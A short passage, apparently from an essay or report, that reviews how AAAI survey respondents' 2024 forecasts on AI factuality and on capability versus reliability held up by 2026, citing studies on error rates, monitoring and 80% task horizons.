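The AAAI respondents who doubted that factuality would be solved soon have been right for about two years. Models in 2026 still sometimes state falsehoods, as nearly everyone expected. Any respondents who expected error rates to stay near their December 2024 level were probably too pessimistic, since leading models have improved.

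Support for the expectation that capability would improve faster than reliability depends on the measure. Rabanser and colleagues' results and the findings on monitoring support it, but the growth of 80% horizons is evidence against it, at least for software tasks with checkable answers. No survey asked researchers to forecast the difference between a model's success on one try and its success on every try, though future surveys could ask them to predict the number from Kelly and colleagues' exam.
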